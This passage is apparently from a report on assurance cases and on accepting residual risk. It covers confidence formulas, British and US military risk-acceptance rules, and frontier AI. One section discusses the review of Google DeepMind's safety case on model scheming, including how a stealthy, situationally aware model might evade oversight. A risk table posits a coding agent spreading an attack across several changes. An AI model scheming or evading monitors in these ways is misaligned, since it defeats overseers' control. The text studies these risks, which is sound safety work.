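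Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the worst case, in which every review was wrong and every alarm marks a real bug. Each bug might cause a failure very rarely, but together they could cause failures unacceptably often. If each of 100 bugs caused a failure once in 100,000 hours, the system would fail about once in 1,000 hours. This calculation requires an estimate of how often a bug causes a failure, but not the reviewers' error rate.

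Reviewers' mistakes may not be independent, since someone who misunderstands one type of alarm may get all alarms of that type wrong. In the extreme case, a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly dismissing all 100 real faults and a 98% chance of making no mistakes. The chance of missing at least one fault is then 2%, compared with 87% if the mistakes were independent, but the expected number of missed faults is two in both cases. A team can therefore add up expected harm without knowing whether its doubts are related, as long as one fault doesn't make another more harmful. It should still look at the worst outcome separately, because missing 100 faults at once is much worse than missing two.

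How errors are spread over time also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that a self-driving car's vision system may misread scenes for many reasons, each rare. If each misreading lasts for a while, the system as a whole may fail quite often. But a misreading may have no consequences if it affects only a single video frame and the car interprets the frames before and after it correctly.

### A limit on the chance that the top-level claim is false

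The top-level claim can be false only if the argument has a gap (a deductiveness doubt), a problem with its evidence (an evidential doubt) or a wrong interior step (an interior doubt). The chance of at least one of these, and so the chance that the claim is false, is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

Imagine 1,000 safety cases, of which 10 have a gap, 20 have misleading evidence and 5 have a wrong interior step. At most 35 cases have a problem, and fewer if some have more than one. So at most 3.5% of the top-level claims are false. The true figure is probably lower, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is flawed.

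The bound holds only if the assessors have identified all the doubts, and they cannot tell from their list whether it is complete. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that nobody has noticed, the bound rises from 3.5% to 5.5%. Removing every known doubt would then reduce it only to 2%.

The evidential term can leave out some of the doubt about a claim. In Assurance 2.0, assessors treat a claim as true once the evidence for it is strong enough, and they record only small, systematic concerns as evidential doubts. If they accept a claim with 97% confidence, the sum must also include the remaining 3% chance that it is false, or the bound may not hold.

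### Sum of doubts and product

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. Both start from the confidence in each item of evidence and each assumption. The product calculation multiplies these figures. The sum-of-doubts calculation subtracts each figure from 1 to get a doubt, adds the doubts, and subtracts the total from 1.

If a claim needs two components and the assessors have 90% confidence in each, the product is 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%. The correct figure depends on how the components' failures are related:

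- If the components never fail together, it is 80%.
- If they fail independently, it is 81%.
- If they always fail together, it is 90%.

Summing the doubts therefore gives a guaranteed minimum level of confidence. Only the product assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues wrote that both calculations do. A shared cause of failure can put the correct figure above both results, so Bloomfield and Rushby were also not quite right to expect reasonable estimates to lie between them.

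The results are close when the doubts are small. With six components at 99% confidence, both calculations give about 94%. With six at 90%, multiplying the confidences gives 53%, while subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 40%.

Barrett and colleagues used both calculations to find out how much confidence the seven-day claim about taking an AI system offline would require. The claim has seven components: three items of evidence, a side condition for each, and the condition that the steps follow one another without delay. If every component has the same confidence p, reaching 95% overall requires

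p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%, by the product, and

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%, by the sum of doubts.

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult for any of the seven, because people understand frontier AI so poorly. They also noted that the claim is a small part of a much larger case, and that even 95% may be too low when the stakes are high. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

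Bloomfield and Rushby had already seen how quickly confidence falls in a large argument. In their example, every claim has three subclaims and a side condition, and each item at the bottom has 99% confidence. Confidence is 96% one level up, 85% after two levels, just over half after three, and under 8% after four. At four levels, the top claim depends on 256 items, and summing their doubts instead gives zero confidence.

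### What replaced the two calculations

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They explained that the results are always very low for the top claim and reflect little of how the argument works.

In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Two different checks should be more convincing than one, but multiplying the two figures gives 85.5%. The team could raise its score to 95% by deleting the static analysis. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby defended the calculations by saying that deleting necessary evidence would break the argument's logic and that assessors could adjust the figures by hand. Barrett and colleagues objected that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

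The new method starts from all the ways in which a claim could be false and considers how many of them each subclaim rules out. The calculation depends on how the subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the old and new calculations for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
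| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each depends on the success of the earlier ones | Product, using confidence given the earlier successes (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the claim | Average, weighted by the importance of each part (here equal) | 85% |
| One rules out everything that the others do | Highest figure | 90% |
| Each checks the whole claim in an independent way | Product of the doubts, subtracted from 1 | 99.7% |

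The old calculations are still useful. Multiplying is exactly right for the seven-day claim, which belongs in the third row. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as warnings, because a single weak subclaim lowers both sharply.

The new method is more sensible than applying one formula everywhere, but it gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The choice of row can move the result from 55% to 99.7%, so a team should have to justify the relationship it assumes as carefully as the figures.

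For the two checks on unreachable code, the new method multiplies doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessors are only 90% confident that the checks are sufficiently different and independent. They multiply by this figure, get about 89.5%, and conclude that the second check adds little. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the second check has once again reduced the score. If the checks turn out not to be independent, the team still has the tests. A better calculation would be

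0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

The weighted average can also be too high. In another example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, including both hazards occurring at once. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the system deals with these, so the weighted average is 90.5%. But the chance that the system deals with all three can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the figures. The 90.5% is better understood as the confidence that the system would handle one problem picked at random according to those weights. It may be useful for estimating average performance, but it overstates confidence that the system can handle every hazard.

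For relationships that don't fit any row of the table, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram showing which uncertain facts depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. They built one for a program tested with an unreliable oracle (the procedure for judging test results). In this model, a faulty program has a 33% chance of passing its tests, which falls to 13% if the team tests only after judging that the specification is easy to test against. They admit that they invented the probabilities, and think such a model is mainly useful for seeing how its parts affect one another.

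### Ignoring residual doubts or giving them a number

Bloomfield and Rushby allow two ways to treat residual doubts in these calculations. A team can ignore them, because the four levels should ensure that their risk is negligible. Or it can put a number on its confidence that a doubt will have no impact. A written justification must then cover the likelihood of harm, its maximum severity and how many times the problem might occur. The number is carried up through the argument like any other confidence figure.

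Ignoring the doubts is simpler, but the result is then only as reliable as their classification. Suppose a team reports 95% confidence but has left out 40 residual doubts, and is 99.9% confident that each will have no impact. Including them by the sum of doubts would reduce the 95% to 91%, which might matter to someone deciding whether to use the system.

Quantifying the doubts makes them visible but hides their severity. A team could be 99.9% confident that one doubt will not delay a treatment and 99.9% confident that another will not kill a patient. The calculation treats the two doubts alike, and only the written justification shows the difference. It seems reasonable to ignore a few doubts that are far below the threshold. If there are many, or some are close to the threshold, the team should probably quantify them and state the severity of each.

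### Whether any of the methods can be trusted

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. For many of the methods, they changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples. They found that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

One of their examples has a claim with about 20 subclaims, all strong except one, which is very weak. Many of the methods still give high confidence in the claim, even though the weak subclaim might concern a deadly hazard.

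In another example, two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If someone divides the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

In a third, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%, though a list that is almost certainly incomplete should invalidate the argument.

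Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples, mainly because assessors must judge an argument logically sound before they calculate anything. A very weak subclaim would fail that check, as would a hazard list with 0.01% confidence. Even if someone skipped the check, confidence in safety would fall to 0.009%, because their formula also multiplies by the confidence in the list.

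This answers the hazard list example well, but it is less convincing for the example with many subclaims, because a moderately weak subclaim could pass the check. If 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 80%, the equal-weighted average is 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their new formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They expect assessors to notice it by looking at the individual figures, which is sensible but relies on the assessors rather than the formula.

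They call the example about dividing a subclaim contrived. They argue that if a team divided one test campaign into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true if each part has to support the whole claim, but if each part covers only its own share, confidence in it need not fall. Weights solve the problem more directly, because ten subclaims that share the original weight leave the average at 72.5%. A team that uses this calculation should therefore weight subclaims by risk rather than count them.

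Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety-case arguments. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that using the calculations only to supplement reviews and logical checks will ease these concerns.

A method that avoids the known counterexamples may still give inaccurate results. Graydon and Holloway observed that people who propose these methods usually present an example with a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or study past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report also relies on illustrative examples. A better test would be to have assessors score old safety cases without knowing what happened next, and then check whether the systems with higher scores had fewer dangerous faults.

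## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

Someone still has to decide whether to accept a residual risk before the system goes into use, even when the risk has been estimated or there is a good reason for having no estimate. Assurance 2.0 gives little guidance on how to make that decision.

### What Assurance 2.0 leaves open

Bloomfield and Rushby want a conscious, recorded decision about every residual doubt. They recommend "best-efforts expert review" for judging the size of the risks and setting the threshold of concern, and hope that historical experience and conservative probability models will help later. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber misuse case and reported that the framework did not appear to contain a method for assessing these risks.

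Two teams could both follow Assurance 2.0 correctly and reach opposite decisions if they use different risk thresholds. Suppose both estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance that a doubt leads to a death. A team with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 may leave the doubt in its case, while a team with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 must remove it.

Bloomfield and Rushby could hardly set a single threshold in a general method because, as they point out, assessment for nuclear power differs from assessment for civil aircraft. But the method could still include a procedure for choosing a threshold and a rule for handling estimates whose range includes it.

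The closest thing Bloomfield and Rushby offer is the sentencing statement, in which assessors record their verdict. The assessor judges the system adequately safe or unsafe, or judges the case insufficient to decide, and gives reasons under suggested headings. These cover, for example, whether the assessor understands the system, has explored doubts, and has identified evidence that could disprove the case. No heading covers which risks the assessor is accepting, or why. Elsewhere in the report, they expect the statement to cover residual doubts and criteria for deployment, so adding such a heading would be a small change. Supplying the criteria is harder, and older industries have done it in several ways.

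### Britain's tolerability limits

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that regulators usually express this duty as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes how the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the idea. It sorts risks into three regions, with guideline limits for the risk of death:

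| Region | A person's annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| **Tolerable** | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
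| **Broadly acceptable** | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

How much argument HSE expects also depends on the region. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites with major accident hazards, the operator must make a specific case for a tolerable risk, in proportion to the size of the risk. For a broadly acceptable risk, following relevant, up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough.

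HSE combined three simpler rules into this scheme, each of which it considered inadequate alone. A rule that gives everyone the same right to protection tends to rely on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. A rule that always requires the best available technology would make furniture factories install the same air-cleaning equipment as medicine factories.

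The limits come from negotiation and precedent as much as from calculation. For accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once, HSE proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and there is even less reason to assume it suits an AI model.

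HSE also says its limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. Gas killed only about one person in 1.5 million each year, but HSE enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid the cost of simple checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

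A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total harm. If 100 million people use a product that gives each of them a 1 in a million annual risk of death, about 100 of them will die from it each year. HSE recognises that the total risk across a population can be unacceptable even when the average risk is low. The developer of a widely used AI model would therefore also need a limit on total harm.

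### Who may accept a risk

In the American military, someone must formally accept the risk from a known hazard before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Who that is depends on the risk's level under the standard MIL-STD-882E. The programme manager can accept a "low" or "medium" risk. A "serious" risk goes to the more senior programme executive officer, and a "high" one to the component acquisition executive, who is more senior still. A representative of the system's users must also agree to accept "serious" and "high" risks.

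Acceptance of a risk is valid only for a particular configuration, use and environment. If the risk increases, the programme needs a new acceptance, even for the same hazard.

This prevents the manager who has to meet the schedule from accepting the largest risks. But it also gives that manager a reason to rate a risk as "medium" rather than "serious", and it passes the hardest decisions to people who may know the system less well. AI developers could have the same difficulty because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the executives who decide on deployment may have limited technical backgrounds.

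Barrett and colleagues (2026) suggest that the decision-maker should write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The decision-maker must show that they can explain and challenge the argument for safety, predict what would happen in new circumstances, and revise their view. They must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. The list seems useful even without the tests, because an executive who cannot follow the argument about a particular doubt should not be the only person accepting it.

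An AI developer could easily copy the military's levels of approval by sending larger risks to its chief executive or board. Getting a users' representative to agree would be harder, because everyone who signs would probably work for the developer, and the people at risk from misuse may never have heard of the product.

### Weighing benefits and gaps in the evidence

With a medical device, the person at risk is usually also the person who benefits. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, therefore sets no general limit on acceptable risk. The manufacturer defines its own criteria and applies them to the risk that remains after its safety measures. If a risk fails the criteria and further measures are impracticable, the manufacturer may still justify it by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. For example, a pump that delivers a life-saving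 drug could be accepted with a risk that would be unacceptable in a pump for vitamins. The manufacturer must also judge the remaining risks as a whole.

The comparison is less convincing when the benefits go to one group and the harm to another. A model may save its users many hours of work and also help a criminal rob someone who has never used it. HSE uses similar reasoning to set a stricter limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society.

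Sometimes the team must weigh a gap in its knowledge without a risk figure. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, call any knowledge gap that prevents complete confidence an "assurance deficit". Testing alone can leave several. For instance, the team may not know whether the testers used the right version of the software or whether anyone corrupted the results before the analysis.

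One proposal is for the team to write two linked arguments. The first is a safety argument, which covers how the design deals with each hazard. The second is a confidence argument, which sets out why readers should believe the safety argument. There, for each inference, piece of evidence or item of context, the team has to give positive reasons to believe it, show that it has looked for the remaining gaps, and justify treating those gaps as too small to cause concern.

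They assess a gap by asking what the missing evidence would probably reveal. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, for example, the team should consider how likely an analysis would be to find one. This question often leads to a remedy, because the team may realise that doing the analysis would be easier than arguing about it.

The separate argument also makes it easy to find what the team has accepted. But Hawkins and colleagues prefer qualitative reasoning and leave numbers to people who find them useful, so someone must still judge what is "too small to cause concern", much as with the threshold in Assurance 2.0.

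### One doubt under two systems

The doubt about old debugging code in the infusion pump shows how the British and American approaches differ. Suppose the assessors estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance that the code kills anyone if hospitals use 2,000 pumps for ten years.

That is 20,000 pump-years, so even a patient who spent a whole year attached to a pump would have a risk of only

(1/2,000) ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 40 million.

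On HSE's scale this is broadly acceptable, but the company should still ask whether a reasonably practicable measure is available. In its 2001 cost-benefit calculations, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes removing a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death worth about £500. If measuring test coverage on the executable cost £5,000, the company might argue that this was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The argument would fail if other manufacturers routinely made this measurement, because HSE relies heavily on established good practice.

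MIL-STD-882E classifies a death as "catastrophic". The chance that a particular pump kills someone during its life is 1 in 4 million, which is below 1 in a million and therefore "improbable" under the standard. Together, these ratings make the risk "medium", which the programme manager can accept. A hazard that could kill cannot get a lower rating unless the engineers eliminate it.

The assessors may have underestimated the risk, or may be unable to defend any estimate:

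| | Britain's tolerability limits | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate is right** | Broadly acceptable. The £5,000 measurement may be disproportionate. | "Medium". The programme manager can accept it. |
| **Risk is ten times higher** | Still broadly acceptable, but the measurement is now worth its cost. | "Serious". A more senior official must accept it, and the users' representative must agree. |
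| **No defensible estimate** | Stricter precautions, with more attention to how bad the harm could be. | For software, work that depends on severity and the software's degree of control. |

HSE's approach mainly affects what the company does next, while the American one mainly affects who has to be persuaded to accept the risk. They don't conflict, so a team could use both, but it would have to be careful with units. If it applied the American probability categories to all 2,000 pumps together instead of to each pump, the risk would be "serious" from the start.

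### How frontier AI developers state acceptable risk

Frontier AI developers have not settled on limits or levels of authority like these. Feakins and colleagues list "setting out an acceptable level of risk" among the ordinary steps of risk management in safety engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step is hard for AI because people usually discuss the harms before any have occurred, so they have to infer the severity and have little evidence for setting a threshold.

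Lee and colleagues suggest using explicit baselines. For example, a government that wants AI to evaluate tenders could compare it with the officials who do this now. Decision-makers then only have to judge whether the AI adds risk, which is easier than defining how much risk is acceptable. The weakness, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody may ever have formally certified the existing people or systems. The comparison also doesn't help decide whether to accept a new kind of danger, because there is no current level of risk to compare it with.

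Many developers use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities a model must have before the developer takes further precautions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, defines critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that these categories omit some risks, such as simple mistakes and a misaligned model in the hands of a malicious user. A model below every threshold may still pose a risk, and the thresholds do not measure how large that risk is.

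The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories commit to defining their own criteria for systemic risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and to holding back any model whose risks don't meet those criteria.

Other documents give the conclusion in words. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and called the risk "very low", though not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and later one on Claude Opus 4.6. Outside reviewers can check whether the reasoning supports the words, but readers may still disagree about what the words mean. HSE uses the same phrase for a 1 in a million chance per year that a particular person dies. For a catastrophe that could kill a million people, reading "very low" as a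 1 in a million annual chance gives one expected death a year, while reading it as 1 in 1,000 gives 1,000.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro makes two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. The second, based on test results, is that the model does not have both.

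The six external reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft of the reviewers' paper, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure, for making its tests public, and for being more open about its defeaters than most published justifications for releasing a model.

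The reviewers were less impressed by the argument that a model would need exceptional stealth. The company argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy. But an AI system works faster than an employee and may produce more than anyone can check, and many copies can share the same flaw. Its overseers may also trust it too much or stop paying attention to alerts.

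They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on the company's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use.

The reviewers used the car industry's three factors, severity, exposure and controllability, to decide how much rigour to expect. Severity was high because the case concerned severe harm. Exposure could be high if staff used the model in their work on products such as Search, Android and Chrome. It was uncertain whether people could keep control, because a model might get around oversight, as the company had recognised. Together, these factors suggested that the system needed very strong assurance, and so a demanding standard for accepting any remaining doubt.

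In the reviewers' reading, the company accepted the risks from its own defeaters without giving numbers or reasons. It would be unfair to criticise the company only for the missing numbers, since the reviewers themselves declined to publish numerical scores for the evidence. The inputs would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. But the company could have explained its decision in words. For instance, it could have written that it accepted the doubt about oversight for this model because the model had failed most of the stealth tests, and that it would stop accepting the doubt when a model passed them.

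The reviewers recommend that other reviewers allow defeaters to remain once the developer has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. They overstate this rule when they write that if a case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted". Taken literally, this would forbid residual doubts altogether. They add that reviewers may want to estimate the risk themselves before they read the developer's figure, so that it does not influence them.

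They also found no statement of what would make the case invalid. According to the model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a critical capability level, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach that level either. But the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company is trying to improve some of them, including situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. A decision to accept the risk that was reasonable for one model could therefore become unreasonable within months, even if nobody made a mistake.

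The reviewers see these gaps as typical of the field rather than peculiar to Google DeepMind. A developer that published no safety case would have avoided this criticism, so it would be a pity if the review discouraged others from publishing.

### Whether a threshold should decide

A developer that adopts a numerical risk threshold still has to choose whether the number should settle the decision or only inform it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It argues that risk thresholds are more principled because they concern the harm itself, but are harder to evaluate reliably. The paper favors giving risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates improve.

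The best argument for deciding by a numerical limit is that people are bad at refusing a release when a lot of money depends on it. A team that has worked on a model for a year can nearly always find a reason why a worrying estimate doesn't apply this time. A limit set in advance makes this harder, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. A limit also protects people who get none of the benefits. For much the same reason, HSE rules out some risks whatever their benefits.

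On the other hand, a binding threshold is only as reliable as the estimate compared with it. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and a doubt is estimated at 1 in 500, halving one uncertain input brings the estimate down to the threshold, and a team under pressure will probably find grounds for doing so. Even regulators with decades of data avoid applying their numbers mechanically. HSE calls its limits guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. ONR describes its targets for situations outside normal operation as similar to reference levels, not legal limits. Operators do not have to use these targets, but inspectors assess the site against them or equivalent ones.

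HSE's limits on harmful substances at work are a useful precedent for capability thresholds. For illnesses such as occupational asthma, exposure over time is often hard to relate to a probability of harm, so HSE limited the concentration in the air, using dose as a substitute for risk. One committee examined the scientific evidence. If it could not set a level with minimal risk to health, another committee recommended a limit that employers could achieve through good practice, taking cost into account. A capability threshold similarly uses test scores as a substitute for risk. However, AI developers have very little data to connect a test score with deaths, whereas toxicologists have data from animals and workers to connect dose with illness.

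It seems best to use a threshold only to block releases, never to approve them. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has to reduce the risk or wait. If it is below, somebody still has to examine the reasoning and ask what else could reasonably be done to reduce the risk. HSE's framework works roughly like this, except that it can permit a risk above the threshold for exceptional reasons. The developer must also decide in advance which figure to compare with the threshold. If the best estimate is 1 in 2,000 but the risk could plausibly be 1 in 200, only the best estimate falls below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Using the higher figure is safer and gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence.

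This rule doesn't help when nobody can defend an estimate. The developer then needs one of the other grounds for going ahead, such as a limit on the possible harm, and has to explain it so that others can check it.

### What an acceptance record should contain

A written record makes the decision to accept a risk easier to question later. The invented entries below concern the infusion pump and RobotCorp, the fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The pump's manufacturer has decided to begin with a six-month trial of 100 pumps. The trial covers 50 pump-years instead of 20,000, so the estimated chance of a death falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 800,000.

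| | Infusion pump | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubt** | The executable may contain old debugging code, because the team measured test coverage on the source code. | The company's checks may miss an attack that the agent spreads over several changes. |
| **Estimate** | A 1 in 800,000 chance of a death during the trial, or 1 in 80,000 if the risk is ten times higher than expected. | None. Planted attacks test only the methods that people have thought of. |
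| **Reason for accepting** | Both figures are well below 1 in 1,000, and the team will measure coverage on the executable during the trial. | Physical limits on the robots' speed and force restrict the harm from any faulty code. |
| **Dissent** | An engineer would rather make the measurement first, which would take a week. | The head of security objects that the limits would not stop a robot from dropping a heavy load. |
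| **Owner** | Head of product safety | Chief executive |
| **Expiry** | End of the trial | After three months, or on any change to the model, its software or its permissions |
| **Reopen if** | A hospital reports an unexplained overdose, or the team finds old code. | A planted attack gets past the checks, or a robot exceeds its limits. |

The engineer's objection to the pump trial may well be right. If the measurement takes only a week, whoever approves the trial should ask why the trial can't wait for it. Without the objection, the entry would look entirely convincing. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people inside and outside the organisation to search for flaws in a safety case, and compare this to a court case with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Their objections are most useful to the decision-maker when the record contains them in full, including those the team rejected.

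The owner of the remaining risk should be a named person with the authority to stop the system. The external reviewers of the Google DeepMind case recommend that organisations rather than individuals author safety cases, so that people can criticise a case without blaming a colleague. This is sensible for the safety argument, but if an organisation accepts a risk, it may be unclear who has to act when the evidence changes.

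If some of the evidence behind an entry has to stay confidential, the reviewers suggest that the developer state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted outsiders examine it if possible.

An expiry date is particularly important for AI. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. A hospital that accepted a risk in March could be using a different model in April without knowing it. The record should identify the model version, and the hospital needs either a contract that requires notice of version changes or a technical check that detects them.

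The conditions for reopening the decision work best if the team writes them before release, while it has no incident to explain away. They should describe events that somebody will notice, such as an unexplained overdose that a nurse can report. "Reopen if the risk increases" is useless because nobody would know when that had happened. The record also has to specify what happens if the acceptance expires and nobody renews it. The default should be to suspend the system or return it to a more limited use until somebody accepts the risk again, because the expiry date has no effect if the system stays in use.
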